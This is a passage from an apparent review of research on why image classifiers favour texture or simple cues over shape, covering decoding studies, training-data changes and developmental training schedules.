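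They link the size of these regions to the complexity of each cue, which they estimated by finding the smallest version of the ResNet that could learn the cue with less than 1 per cent error. Colour needed about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. Earlier theoretical work had found that the upper limit on a function's probability under random weights shrinks exponentially as the function becomes more complex. The match is imperfect, because the region for shape was larger than the one for size even though shape needed more weights. The theory also concerns weights drawn at random, whereas gradient descent moves through parameter space in a particular direction, as the theorem on slabs illustrates.

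Like networks, people settle on one predictive cue among several, but they choose a different one. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) taught people and convolutional networks to sort unfamiliar objects by shape or by other cues. People concentrated on shape and overlooked many of the other cues, even when these predicted the category better. When several cues were valid, people learned only one. The networks favoured the cues other than shape and used them more as they became more predictive, even after earlier training had given the networks a shape bias. The researchers attribute people's choice of cue to constraints from previous experience, which a network trained on a new dataset lacks.

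### From artificial data to photographs

In a photograph nobody has set the cues in advance, so a test for simplicity bias first needs a definition that does without them. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, define it as dependence on a few directions of the input. Let $P$ be an operation that keeps only those directions and $P_\perp$ one that keeps all the others. A network $f$ has the bias if, for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

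$$f(Px + P_\perp x') \approx f(x)$$

and if a second network, trained only on $P_\perp x$, can still predict the label accurately. The first condition means that the network's output stays the same when everything outside the few directions comes from another example. The second means that it is ignoring something useful.

They prove that the bias arises in infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer when a single threshold on one input separates the classes, the other inputs need more complex boundaries, and all inputs vary independently within each class. Their result covers a wider range of data than the theorem of Shah and colleagues. If training converges, it also describes the end of training rather than an early stage.

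For photographs, Morwani and colleagues took the 2,048 activations that an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 produces for each image and trained a small network on them. This network correctly classified 79.5 per cent of images from ten ImageNet classes. When the researchers kept each image's components along ten directions and replaced the rest with those of a different image, accuracy fell only to 75.9 per cent. On bird photographs with land or water backgrounds, keeping three directions gave 91.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 91.9 per cent for the complete input. Networks trained on the remaining directions also did well.

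These results show that the small network leaves useful information unused, but not that it learned the easiest visual cue. One direction in ResNet-50's activations may combine fur, ears and colour. A two-class linear classifier also depends on a single direction regardless of what it has learned, so a low number of directions is informative only together with the second condition.

Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, trained networks on images, including tissue samples, fabrics and ground surfaces, where fine patterns distinguish the classes. They split each image into components ranging from gradual changes in brightness to fine detail, then trained a new network for each set of components they removed from both the training and test images. Networks trained on complete images relied mostly on a few of the most gradual components.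 Removing those components raised accuracy by up to 10 per cent.

Removing part of an image cannot add information about its class, so the slow components must have been interfering with training. This is the closest parallel in real images to the noisy simple feature that displaced perfect ones. Alternatively, removing slow changes in brightness may even out the lighting and make training easier in general. The effect also depends on the data, since accuracy rose by only 0.6 per cent on CIFAR-10, a collection of images of everyday objects and animals. The cue displaced here was fine texture, which researchers comparing shape and texture usually treat as the easy one.

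*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for more research on the training process, raises a different doubt. Networks tend to learn simple statistics, such as the average difference between classes, before more complex ones. But simple patterns may also be more common in natural data, so networks may just be learning whatever occurs most often. This could explain some results on photographs, but not the slab experiments, because every feature in them is present in every example.

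### More data and other ways of training

If a simple cue is less reliable than a complex one, a larger training set should make the difference matter more. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn this into a quantitative theory by treating learning as compression. Suppose someone wants to send a list of $N$ labels to a person who already has the images. They can send a rule for predicting the labels and then corrections for the cases it gets wrong. The total cost in bits, leaving out randomness that no rule can remove, is

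$$\text{cost} = L(\text{rule}) + N \cdot D(\text{rule})$$

where $L$ is the length of the rule and $D$ the average cost of correction per label. If a colour rule takes 100 bits plus 0.5 per label, and a shape rule 1,000 bits plus 0.2 per label, colour is cheaper up to 3,000 images and shape beyond that.

The researchers tested this with coloured digits that also carried a small watermark. They varied the reliability and complexity of the cues, then compared the number of images at which the theory predicted a switch between cues with the number at which trained networks switched. The two numbers had a correlation of 0.976, although the theory assumes a sudden switch and the networks switched gradually. More data did not always help, because with enough images the networks switched from the digit to the watermark, which was more predictive in training but harder to learn and useless outside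 the training data.

This theory may also explain why the networks of Shah and colleagues kept relying on a noisy feature when they had enough examples to learn the perfectly predictive ones. A training set can be large enough to teach a complex feature when no other is available, yet too small to justify switching to it from a simple one. However, Marty and colleagues estimate a rule's length from the number of examples a network needs to learn it, so their theory uses how quickly networks learn each cue to predict which one they will choose. It does not explain why they learn colour quickly.

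*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) uses the neural tangent kernel to study why networks settle on the easiest predictive cue. The kernel is a table of how much a training step on one image changes the network's output for another. A network learns labels fastest when they fit the strongest patterns in this table. The paper proves results for linear networks, and in realistic datasets it measures how available a cue is by how well the cue fits the table.

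The speed of learning also depends on the optimiser, the rule that uses the error signal to change the weights. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) credits Vasudeva and colleagues with a result for two-layer linear networks. Starting from small weights, ordinary gradient descent learns the patterns in the data one after another, the strongest first. An idealised form of Muon, a newer optimiser, learns them all at the same speed and so loses this kind of simplicity bias. The paper warns that faster learning may come with more reliance on spurious features, so removing the bias does not guarantee that a network uses better cues.

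Yunis (2026) intervenes more directly in the doctoral thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*. Yunis treats the strongest directions in a network's weight matrices as the simple features and trains further networks with those directions blocked. After several rounds, the middle layers contained substantially more decodable information about the CIFAR photographs, the part of each MNIST-CIFAR input that ordinarily trained networks ignore.

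## Is shape information present in networks that do not use it?

A network that labels an image of a cat with elephant skin as "elephant" may never have computed the cat's shape, or it may have computed the shape but given it too little weight. If the network already represents the shape, training a new output layer may be enough to make use of it, but a network that never learned the feature needs different training.

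### Reading a cue from a frozen network

A decoding experiment can separate the two cases, at least roughly. A linear classifier learns to predict the shape class from the activations $a$ at one layer of a frozen network. It gives each class $c$ the score

$$w_c \cdot a + b_c$$

and picks the class with the highest score. Training changes only the weights $w_c$ and the constants $b_c$. The researcher compares the classifier's accuracy on test images with how often the network's own answer matches the shape, and repeats the procedure at other layers to find where the information appears and disappears. The classifier has to be simple because the pixels contain the shape too, and a powerful classifier could work it out by itself.

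Hermann and colleagues trained two decoders on the cue-conflict images of Geirhos and colleagues, one for the 16 shape classes and one for the 16 texture classes.

| Correct answers (%) | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, own answers | 19 | 32 |
| AlexNet, decoder on convolutional layers | 78 | 66 |
| ResNet-50, own answers | 16 | 45 |
| ResNet-50, decoder on the last maps | 66 | 81 |

In AlexNet, shape was easier to decode than texture throughout the convolutional layers, even though the network's answers favoured texture. In the later fully connected layers, where every output depends on every input, shape became less decodable and texture more so. In ResNet-50, shape became less decodable at the step that averages each feature map over all positions. Hermann and colleagues infer that the classification stages of both networks remove shape information. This makes sense for ResNet-50,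 since averaging preserves how strongly a feature is present but not where it is. However, averaging also reduces about 100,000 numbers to 2,048, and a decoder may do worse simply because it has fewer inputs.

The comparison with the networks' own answers also favours the decoder, which was trained on conflict images, whereas the networks were trained only on ordinary photographs. In ResNet-50, decoding raised texture accuracy by 36 points and shape accuracy by 50, so much of the gap is probably due to this advantage. The shape decoder may also have benefited from how the images were split. The test set contained 40 per cent of them, as expected if it included every image with a held-out object photograph or a held-out texture photograph. If so, about three quarters of the test images showed an object photograph that had already appeared in training with another texture. The decoder's 66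 per cent accuracy is still far above chance, so ResNet-50's last maps clearly contain shape information that its answers do not reflect. Some of this information may concern local contours, which style transfer preserves, rather than the whole outline.

### How much of a layer carries shape

Decoding accuracy does not reveal how much of a layer responds to shape. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, estimated this by comparing a network's responses to pairs of images. Two copies of one photograph in different styles share a shape, and two different photographs in the same style share a texture. If unit $i$ carries shape, its activations should be correlated across the pairs that share a shape. With a correlation of $\rho_i$, the two activations share at least

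$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-\rho_i^2)$$

of information, assuming that the unit's activations follow a bell curve. The researchers added up the correlations over all units and used the totals to divide the 2,048 units of the last stage into shape, texture and a remainder.

| | Shape units | Texture units |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary photographs | 349 | 692 |
| ResNet-50, stylised photographs only | 536 | 477 |
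| ResNet-50, both, then ordinary only | 376 | 640 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 276 | 841 |

These figures are shares of a total, not counts of units that respond to shape alone. BagNet receives only 9-pixel patches and so cannot detect an outline, yet the method assigns 276 of its units to shape. Most of the 349 units assigned to shape in ResNet-50 could therefore reflect tiny pieces of contour, or a minimum that the method gives to any network.

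In the ordinary ResNet-50, the share of shape units rose from 12.5 per cent in the first of five stages to 17 per cent in the last, while the share of texture units fell from 42 to 34 per cent. Training on stylised photographs barely changed the first three stages but raised the shape share in the last to 26 per cent. The change in preference therefore seems to come mostly from how the late layers use early features that are similar in both networks.

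Islam and colleagues also tested whether the frozen network retains an object's silhouette. They trained a small read-out network of three convolutional layers to mark the pixels that belong to an object, using only ResNet-50's last activations. The average overlap with the correct regions was 79.8 per cent, close to the 82.2 per cent from training the entire network for the task. With an untrained ResNet-50, it was 58.0 per cent. The silhouette information developed early in training. After 10 of 90 passes through ImageNet, the read-out achieved 97 per cent of its final score, which is about 89 per cent of its final improvement over the untrained network.

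A network can find a silhouette in an ordinary photograph without recognising any shape, for example by separating fur from grass. The read-out probably worked partly this way. When the researchers restricted it to the units most specific to either shape or texture, the texture units of the ImageNet-trained network gave better silhouettes than its shape units. On stylised photographs, the overlap for this network dropped to 45.7 per cent.

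The object's class was even harder to recover. When the read-out had to classify each pixel in the stylised photographs, the overlap was only 8.5 per cent. Even the network trained on stylised images scored only 26.4 per cent on this task, compared with 60.3 per cent for silhouettes. Classifying pixels is harder than finding silhouettes in any case, but the size of the gap suggests that a network can encode where an object is without connecting its outline to a class.

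Newer networks retain more of this information when texture is unhelpful. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports a similar test on 25 vision transformers. Linear decoders learned from photographs to tell object patches from background patches, and were then tested on images with both regions filled with random textures or colours. Accuracy did not fall at all for several networks, but it fell substantially for most of the networks trained on class labels. In early layers, the decoders worked on photographs but dropped to about chance on the altered images, so they had relied on superficial regularities.

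The study also shows that information can be decodable without being linked to a particular judgement. A decoder trained directly on symmetric patterns identified the symmetric regions well. Decoders trained on photographs did not treat those regions as objects, although they did treat regions surrounded by background as objects. The networks evidently encode symmetry, but not as a sign of an object. The researchers add that their method cannot establish how the networks use any of this information for recognition.

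### Simple and complex features in one network

Researchers impose the categories "shape" and "texture" on a network. Fel and colleagues instead started from the features that a ResNet-50 had learned. They described its activations just before the output as sums of 10,000 recurring patterns, ten per class, which preserved over 99 per cent of the network's predictions. They give a feature a high complexity score if a linear decoder can read it only late in the network.

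The simple features include sky, sea and watermarks, and the most complex include whiskers. Features for parts of the human body fall in between, although ImageNet has no general class for people. The researchers chose these names after grouping similar features and generating images that strongly activate each group, so the names are interpretations.

The network builds the two ends of the scale differently. Each block of a ResNet adds something to a copy of its input:

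$$f_{\ell+1}(x) = f_\ell(x) + g_\ell(f_\ell(x))$$

For the 100 simplest features, the copied part $f_\ell(x)$ contained nearly all of the final information after the third block, and later blocks mostly passed it along. The 100 most complex features developed gradually, and both parts of the sum contributed to them. Complex features also tended to appear later in training, but with many exceptions, since the correlation between a feature's complexity and how late it became decodable was nearly 0.5.

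The features' effect on the decision is easy to calculate because the output layer only multiplies and adds. If $z_i$ is the amount of feature $i$ in an image and $w_i$ is its weight for the predicted class, the feature contributes $w_i z_i$ to the score, and its importance is the average size of this product. Importance was unrelated to complexity after one pass through the training data, but after 90 passes the simple features contributed the most.

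Although most complex features contributed little individually, removing them step by step, starting with the most complex, noticeably reduced accuracy. A network with a simplicity bias can therefore depend on many complex features, each with a small effect.

Fel and colleagues also found that the most important 1 per cent of features became simpler during training, meaning that a linear decoder could read them from earlier layers, while average complexity rose and then levelled off. They acknowledge that these features may only have become easier to read, because early in training the layers may not yet present information in a form that suits a linear decoder.

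The link between simplicity and importance may also result partly from how the two are measured. The information in the complexity score equals a feature's variance multiplied by the share of that variance the decoder can predict. A feature with a larger variance is therefore scored as simpler, and it usually contributes more to the class scores. Fel and colleagues report that the variance is typically near 1, which would limit this effect.

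### Strong activations and important features

A feature may have weak activations in an ImageNet network because it is complex or because it is less useful, and it is hard to tell which. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) separated these explanations by training networks to predict an easy and a hard feature through separate outputs. Each input had 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The trained networks predicted both perfectly on new inputs.

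To measure how strongly each feature appears in the layer before the output, the researchers predicted the activations from the feature's value alone. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of activations for input $x$, $\bar\phi$ its average and $\hat\phi_f(x)$ the best linear prediction from feature $f$, the share of variance that the feature explains is

$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_x \lVert \phi(x)-\hat\phi_f(x)\rVert^2}{\sum_x \lVert \phi(x)-\bar\phi\rVert^2}$$

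*Representation biases*, the follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports that the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one only about 5 per cent, yet the network used both. Shifting the activations along the direction for the hard feature could reverse the network's answers about that feature without affecting its answers about the easy one. This required a smaller shift than the easy feature did, as expected of a signal with less variance.

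Part of the gap comes from the order of learning, since it narrowed when the network learned the hard feature first. The rest seems to come from the number of ways to compute a hard feature. For example, to detect that exactly one of two digits is on, a network can check that at least one is on but not both, or look for each of the two valid combinations separately. These methods leave different patterns in the activations, which spreads the signal. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and counted every pattern of its four digits, the gap disappeared.

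Inferring a network's features from its largest activation patterns can miss features that are present. Principal component analysis, a common method, finds the directions in which activations vary most and discards the rest. In one of these networks, the two largest components preserved the easy feature perfectly, but the hard feature could not be decoded above chance until the researchers kept at least four. Someone who plotted only the first two would see two clusters and could conclude that the network computes only the easy feature.

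Measures of similarity have the same weakness. Two networks trained on the same pair of hard features could look less similar to each other than to a network trained on easy ones. Hermann and colleagues classified conflict images by their five nearest neighbours in the activations of another ResNet-50, and the result matched the texture for 60.5 per cent of images and the shape for 4.3 per cent. A method based on distances can therefore miss shape information that a trained decoder might find. The preference test of Tartaglini and colleagues could also miss it, because it compares activations by their cosine.

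A feature can dominate a network's activations even if others are easier to learn. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to report colour, texture and shape together from pictures of single objects. Colour dominated the activations of plain convolutional networks, but shape dominated those of ResNets, even though the ResNets had learned shape last. With three objects in each picture, colour and texture were more prominent than shape in the activations of both kinds of network.

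### Failures to learn and failures to use

When a standard convolutional network follows the texture in a conflict image, it mostly fails to use shape information that it has. A linear decoder can recover the shape class from the last convolutional maps, so these maps contain the features needed to tell 16 shapes apart, at least as local contours. ResNet-50 then loses some of this information when it averages over positions. None of these experiments altered the decodable shape signal to see whether the network's answers changed, so it remains uncertain how much that signal contributes to ordinary recognition.

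In experiments by Lonnqvist and colleagues, training a new output layer while the other layers stayed frozen made networks much more accurate on objects with broken outlines, so the original output layer had left useful information unused. The networks were still much less accurate than people. This suggests that the frozen layers lack features that people have, although the new layer may also have had too few training images.

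Training a new output layer does not necessarily make a network use a feature it has learned but ignores. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations of networks that had learned both an easy and a hard feature. When both features predicted the new label well, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. Hermann and colleagues' decoder recovered shape from conflict images because texture did not predict the shape label in those images.

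By contrast, the networks of Shah and colleagues that relied on a noisy simple feature and memorised the exceptions seem to have failed to learn the complex features. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a decoder trained to recover shape from the outputs of CLIP and DINOv2, which are much larger networks. The paper concludes that these outputs do not contain complete shape information. A network trained specifically to match shapes did well, so the task was not too hard. The paper suggests that CLIP and DINOv2 had seen many real scenes but few abstract two-dimensional shapes. However, a decoder's failure is weaker evidence than a success, because a different decoder might have succeeded.

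There is not yet enough evidence to tell whether these networks represent how parts are arranged. Doshi and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on animals made from the same pieces, and its activations reflected the pieces more than the animal. But they compared activations by similarity, which can miss a weak feature that the network has learned. A more direct test would be to train a decoder on such images, with each piece appearing equally often in every class.

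## How far does the training data decide which cues are used?

A standard ResNet-50 contains shape information that its classifications often do not reflect. This could be because convolutional layers make texture easier to learn, or because ImageNet's photographs and labels reward texture more. To separate these causes, researchers keep the architecture fixed and change the training images, their labels or their order.

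### Large letters made of small ones

Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on pictures of a large letter built from copies of a smaller one, such as an H made of small Ts. The psychologist David Navon introduced such figures in the 1970s to study how people process a whole and its details. The set has 3,250 images, which show every pair of different letters in five positions and at random tilts. Some networks had to name the large letter and others the small one. The test images for the large-letter task used small letters that had not appeared in training, and vice versa. The two tasks have the same best possible score, so they compare shape and texture more fairly than style-transfer images do.

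Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet learned it with fewer images and less training time. A BagNet limited to 17-pixel patches did better on the small letters, which suggests that the large ones cannot be recognised well from small patches alone.

Ordinary convolutional networks can therefore learn shape readily when the labels require it. The experiment does not show which cue they would use if both predicted the label. Letters are also easier shapes than cats, because their outlines vary only in tilt.

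### Repainting ImageNet

In ImageNet, shape and texture both usually predict the label. Geirhos and colleagues removed most of the information from texture by building Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which a program repaints each photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. They used 79,434 paintings and AdaIN, a style-transfer method fast enough to process more than a million images.

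AdaIN works on the feature maps of a trained network. Let $F_i(p)$ be the value of map $i$ at position $p$ for the photograph, with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ over all positions, and let $\mu'_i$ and $\sigma'_i$ be the same quantities for the painting. The method computes

$$F'_i(p) = \sigma'_i\,\frac{F_i(p)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i} + \mu'_i$$

and a second network turns the new maps back into an image. Each map keeps its pattern of high and low values, so a cat's contours tend to survive. How strong each feature is on average, and how much it varies, now comes from the painting. Because the choice of painting has nothing to do with the label, a cat and a truck are equally likely to end up with the same brush strokes, and a network gains nothing by learning them. The repainting also replaces much of the colour, so it removes more than texture.

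This training raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22 to 81 per cent. Geirhos and colleagues made their cue-conflict test images with a different style-transfer method so that the result would not depend on a single technique. The overlap between training and test may still matter. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, object that the cue-conflict test images are close to the training distribution of a network trained on stylised images.

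Geirhos and colleagues also trained BagNets on the repainted images, to find out whether small patches still suffice.

| Correct class among five best guesses (%) | Photographs only | Trained on photographs, tested on repainted images | Repainted images only | Trained on repainted images, tested on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 16.4 | 79.0 | 82.6 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4 | 4.2 | 48.9 | 53.0 |
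| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3 | 2.5 | 29.3 | 32.6 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0 | 1.4 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

When trained and tested on repainted images, ResNet-50 scores 14 points lower than it does with photographs, while the BagNet with the smallest patches scores 60 points lower. Local patches are clearly no longer enough for high accuracy, but the results do not show that ResNet-50 learned to use the arrangement of a whole object. The BagNet with 33-pixel patches still has the right class among its top five guesses for almost half of the images, compared with 0.5 per cent for random guessing, so repainting leaves a good deal of information in local contours. Repainting also damages those contours, and a network may need a larger area to collect enough weak local evidence.

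Features learned from repainted images work fairly well on photographs, which contain the same shapes, but features learned from photographs mostly fail on repainted images. This would be expected if networks trained on photographs rely on surface patterns that repainting destroys.

### Why small crops favour texture

The usual training recipe for ImageNet also unintentionally weakens shape as a cue. It cuts a random rectangle out of each photograph, covering between 8 and 100 per cent of the area, stretches it to the standard input size and keeps the original label. Roughly a fifth of these crops contain less than a quarter of the image. If a cat fills the frame, a crop that small may show a piece of flank or half a face. Almost every crop contains fur, but few contain the complete outline, and the visible part of the outline varies from crop to crop. Fur therefore predicts "cat" more consistently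 than the outline does.

Hermann and colleagues tested this explanation by training on fixed centre crops instead of random ones. Shape bias rose from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent in ResNet-50, from 28.2 to 37.5 in AlexNet, from 11.2 to 15.8 in VGG-16 and from 23.1 to 27.9 in Inception-ResNet v2. In ResNet-50 the share of all test images classified by shape also rose, from 11.7 to 16.3 per cent, so the increase in shape bias was not only due to the network getting worse at classifying by texture. But accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6 to 70.7 per cent, because random crops also give the network more varied examples.

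A centre crop thus changes two things, showing more of the object and showing the same view every time. In a further experiment the researchers kept the crops random but raised their minimum size in steps from 8 to 64 per cent of the image. Shape bias rose as the crops grew, which supports the explanation that small crops hide the outline.

They then added colour distortion, blur and random noise, which resemble changes in lighting and viewing conditions. They applied each alteration to half of the training images. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 trained with random crops as they added each alteration to the previous ones.

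| Training (each row adds to the one above) | Shape bias (%) | Shape answers, all test images (%) | Texture answers, all test images (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 19.5 | 11.7 | 48.4 | 76.6 |
| Colour distortion | 25.8 | 15.3 | 44.2 | 76.9 |
| Blur | 30.7 | 17.2 | 38.8 | 76.8 |
| Noise | 36.1 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 75.9 |
| Crops of at least 64 per cent | 48.7 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 73.5 |
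| Alterations more frequent | 55.2 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 72.0 |
| Training three times as long | 62.2 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 71.1 |

The share of shape answers more than tripled, so the rise in shape bias is not just due to a smaller denominator. Colour distortion and blur together added 11 points of shape bias without lowering accuracy. Larger crops raised shape bias more than any other single change, but they also lowered accuracy the most. None of the training images were stylised, so the objection about overlap with the test is weaker here than for Stylized-ImageNet.

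Of the alterations used alone, noise raised shape bias the most, to 30.7 per cent. A filter that reduces an image to its edges raised it only to 24.8 per cent, which is surprising if removing texture is all that matters. This may be because the other half of the training images still had their textures, so the network could learn separate features for the two kinds of image.

### Changing only the labels

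All of these experiments change the pictures. Li, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, kept the pictures the same and changed what the network had to call them. They combined pairs of ImageNet photographs, taking the shape from one and the texture from the other, to produce images such as a chimpanzee with the surface of a lemon. Since the texture comes from another labelled photograph instead of a painting, either cue can supply the label. If $y_s$ is the label of the shape image and $y_t$ that of the texture image, the training label is

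$$\tilde y = \gamma\,y_s + (1-\gamma)\,y_t$$

The target label is "chimpanzee" when $\gamma = 1$ and "lemon" when $\gamma = 0$. Li and colleagues recommend $\gamma = 0.8$, which sets the target probabilities at 80 per cent for "chimpanzee" and 20 per cent for "lemon". The network can match them only if it recognises both. The researchers mix these images with ordinary photographs and call the method debiased training.

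The labels alone made a clear difference. Networks trained with shape labels classified 27.9 per cent of a set of sketches correctly, compared with 23.8 per cent after ordinary training, but they did slightly worse on photographs of materials (73.3 per cent against 74.6). Texture labels raised accuracy on materials to 79.2 per cent and hardly changed accuracy on sketches. Training with both kinds of label gave better results than ordinary training on both tests, with 28.4 per cent on sketches and 75.8 per cent on materials.

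On ImageNet itself, training with both shape and texture labels raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.4 to 76.9 per cent. The gain is small, but training with either kind of label alone produced none, and neither did ordinary training for twice as long, which takes about the same amount of computation. ResNet-50 can evidently learn more of both cues at once, so it can use shape more without using texture less.

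### Tissue, farmland and everyday objects

If the data decide which cues a network uses, the same architecture should use different cues in fields where different properties identify the classes. Burgert and colleagues tested this by training ResNet-50 on five datasets each of everyday photographs, medical images, and satellite and aerial images. They used the same basic training recipe throughout, then removed one cue at a time, as in their comparison of networks and people. Because the datasets have different numbers of classes, they rescaled every accuracy $a$ so that guessing counts as 0 and accuracy on the original images as 1:

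$$\frac{a_{\text{altered}} - a_{\text{chance}}}{a_{\text{original}} - a_{\text{chance}}}$$

With four equally common classes, for example, a fall in accuracy from 85 to 55 per cent gives (55 − 25)/(85 − 25) = 0.5.

Networks for everyday photographs again depended most on local shape. Medical networks depended more on colour, although results varied considerably between datasets. Smoothing textures reduced accuracy moderately for tissue slides and blood cells but little for skin lesions and retinas, and removing colour could not affect chest X-rays, which are already grey. Smoothing textures substantially reduced the accuracy of satellite networks on all five datasets, and these networks also depended on colour. Their reliance on texture makes sense, since a field of crops or a residential area has a characteristic pattern but no fixed outline.

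The comparison has the same weakness as the test with everyday categories, because the same operation may remove more of a cue in one field than in another. In an aerial photograph a house or a car may be only a few pixels wide, so a filter that smooths texture can also erase small objects. A stained tissue slide converted to grey is unlike any image the network trained on, and the network might manage well without colour if it had trained on grey slides. Still, the networks share one architecture and one training recipe, so the differences between fields must come from the images and their classes.

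### When shape is the wrong cue

These results suggest that shape is not the better cue in general. Li and colleagues give examples from ImageNet. A network trained to use shape does well on obelisks but poorly on fur coats, which have much the same outline as other clothes, and it labelled one fur coat a poncho. A network trained to use texture labelled the same coat an Egyptian cat. It is hard to tell lemons from oranges without texture, or lions from tabby cats without shape. Texture is also unreliable for recognising trolleybuses, because the advertisements on their sides change.

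Favouring shape is a mistake when classes share an outline or have none, or when the diagnosis depends on the surface. In a study of skin-lesion classification cited by Burgert and colleagues, Lucieri, Schmeisser and colleagues (2022) warn that pushing medical networks towards shape may be counterproductive. Shape is more useful when surfaces vary for reasons unrelated to the class, as they do for trolleybuses. The choice therefore depends on which cue will stay reliable where the network is used, and scores on cue-conflict images do not measure this reliability.

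### Training that starts with poor vision

Recent work changes the images over the course of training. Newborns see a blurred, low-contrast world with little colour, and their vision takes years to mature, whereas networks are usually trained on sharp colour photographs from the start. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) converts measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 into a training schedule. In one version, each pass through the training data represents two months of life.

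Three alterations to the training images weaken as the simulated age increases. The images become less blurred, and they go from grey to colour. The third alteration imitates poor contrast sensitivity. The program splits each image into waves, from gradual changes in brightness to fine detail, and deletes those weaker than a threshold that falls with age. All tests use unaltered images.

An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories had a shape bias of 34 per cent and an accuracy of 63.0 per cent. The mildest of three training schedules raised shape bias to 70 per cent and accuracy to 65.0 per cent. The middle one raised shape bias to 83 per cent but lost 4.3 points of accuracy, and the strongest raised it to 90 per cent, which is within the human range. The middle schedule also raised shape bias in eight other architectures, including vision transformers.

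When Lu and colleagues tested the parts of the schedule separately, the contrast threshold alone gave a shape bias of 73 per cent and blur alone only 41 per cent. They suggest that strong waves mostly carry an object's overall structure, while the weak waves that the threshold removes carry texture. But fine detail in photographs usually consists of weak waves, so the threshold removes much of what blur removes. Contrast sensitivity also matures more slowly than sharpness, so the network trains with reduced contrast for longer than with blur. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the difference in shape bias comes from the kind of alteration or its amount.

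The order of the images matters to some extent. A control network that received the same alterations in random order gave fewer shape answers than one that received them in order of age, especially in the middle and later parts of training. Adding degraded images therefore does not by itself reproduce the whole effect.

Raj and Gandhi (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, found that the effect of early training on blurred images does not last by itself. They blurred images during the first fifth of training, and the network became much worse at blurred images soon after it switched to sharp ones. They therefore kept mixing in earlier levels of blur, and in their CIFAR-10 schedule a fifth of the images in the final stage are still blurred. The benefits they report for distorted images therefore cannot come from the early period alone. The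 network's accuracy on ordinary images was slightly lower, which partly agrees with earlier work that found lasting harm from early blur.

Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, extend the idea to networks that learn from video without labels. Their images also become sharper and more colourful during training, and the training pulls together the activations for neighbouring frames, which usually show the same object from slightly different angles. They report that each of these three components improves recognition of corrupted images, as does the combination.

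Lu and colleagues also tested whether their networks recognise larger shapes, using pictures in which the parts of a scene form the outline of something else. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 named the hidden shape in 8.7 per cent of cases, a network trained on stylised images in 14.3 per cent, and one trained with the strongest infant schedule in 36.2 per cent. This test gives better evidence that a network uses large-scale shape than a high shape bias does, since the stylised network also has a high shape bias but did much worse on this test than the infant-schedule network. However, these hidden shapes tend to stand out when a viewer squints, so training on blurred, low-contrast images may be unusually good preparation for the test.

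### Learning from a camera that records edges

An event camera records only changes in each pixel's brightness. When the camera or the scene moves, contours produce many signals and uniform surfaces produce none, so the recordings emphasise edges. Kihara and colleagues asked whether a network for ordinary photographs could learn a preference for shape from these recordings.

They used distillation, in which one network, the student, learns to imitate the probabilities that another, the teacher, assigns to the classes. The teacher was a ResNet-34 trained on event recordings of ImageNet pictures. For every photograph, the student received the correct label and the teacher's probabilities for the matching recording. Its loss was

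$$\mathcal L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{label}} + \alpha\,T^2\,\mathcal L_{\text{teacher}}$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{label}}$ penalises wrong labels and $\mathcal L_{\text{teacher}}$ penalises differences from the teacher's probabilities. The number $T$ flattens those probabilities so that the less likely classes count for more. With the researchers' main settings, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $T = 3$, the weights are 0.8 for the label and 1.8 for the teacher, so the teacher's influence is larger than the value of $\alpha$ suggests.

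The student's shape bias was 37.5 per cent, compared with 21.2 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-34. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 73.9 to 69.7 per cent. It also depended less on colour: it kept 93 per cent of its accuracy on grey images, while the ordinary network kept 84 per cent. The student never received an event recording. As in the experiment by Li and colleagues, the photographs still contained all their texture, and the change came from the answers the network was trained to give.

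When the teacher had learned from edge drawings that a program made from the photographs, instead of from event-camera recordings, the student's shape bias reached only 27.0 per cent, although it did about as well on sketches. Event recordings may increase shape bias more because they also capture how steeply brightness changes.

The recordings came from a camera pointed at photographs on a monitor, so they lack the depth and independent motion of a real scene. Kihara and colleagues found the shift towards shape in all five convolutional architectures they tested, but the two largest networks benefited less from the event-trained teacher than ResNet-34 did.

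## How far do architecture, training objective and scale decide it?

Changing only the training images can switch a ResNet-50's preference from texture to shape. But most image models released since 2020 differ from ResNet-50 in more than their training data. Many are transformers, many learned from captions or unlabelled images, and some are far larger. These newer models tend to have a higher shape bias, but developers usually change several things at once, so one can rarely tell from a model's score which change mattered.

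### Learning without class labels

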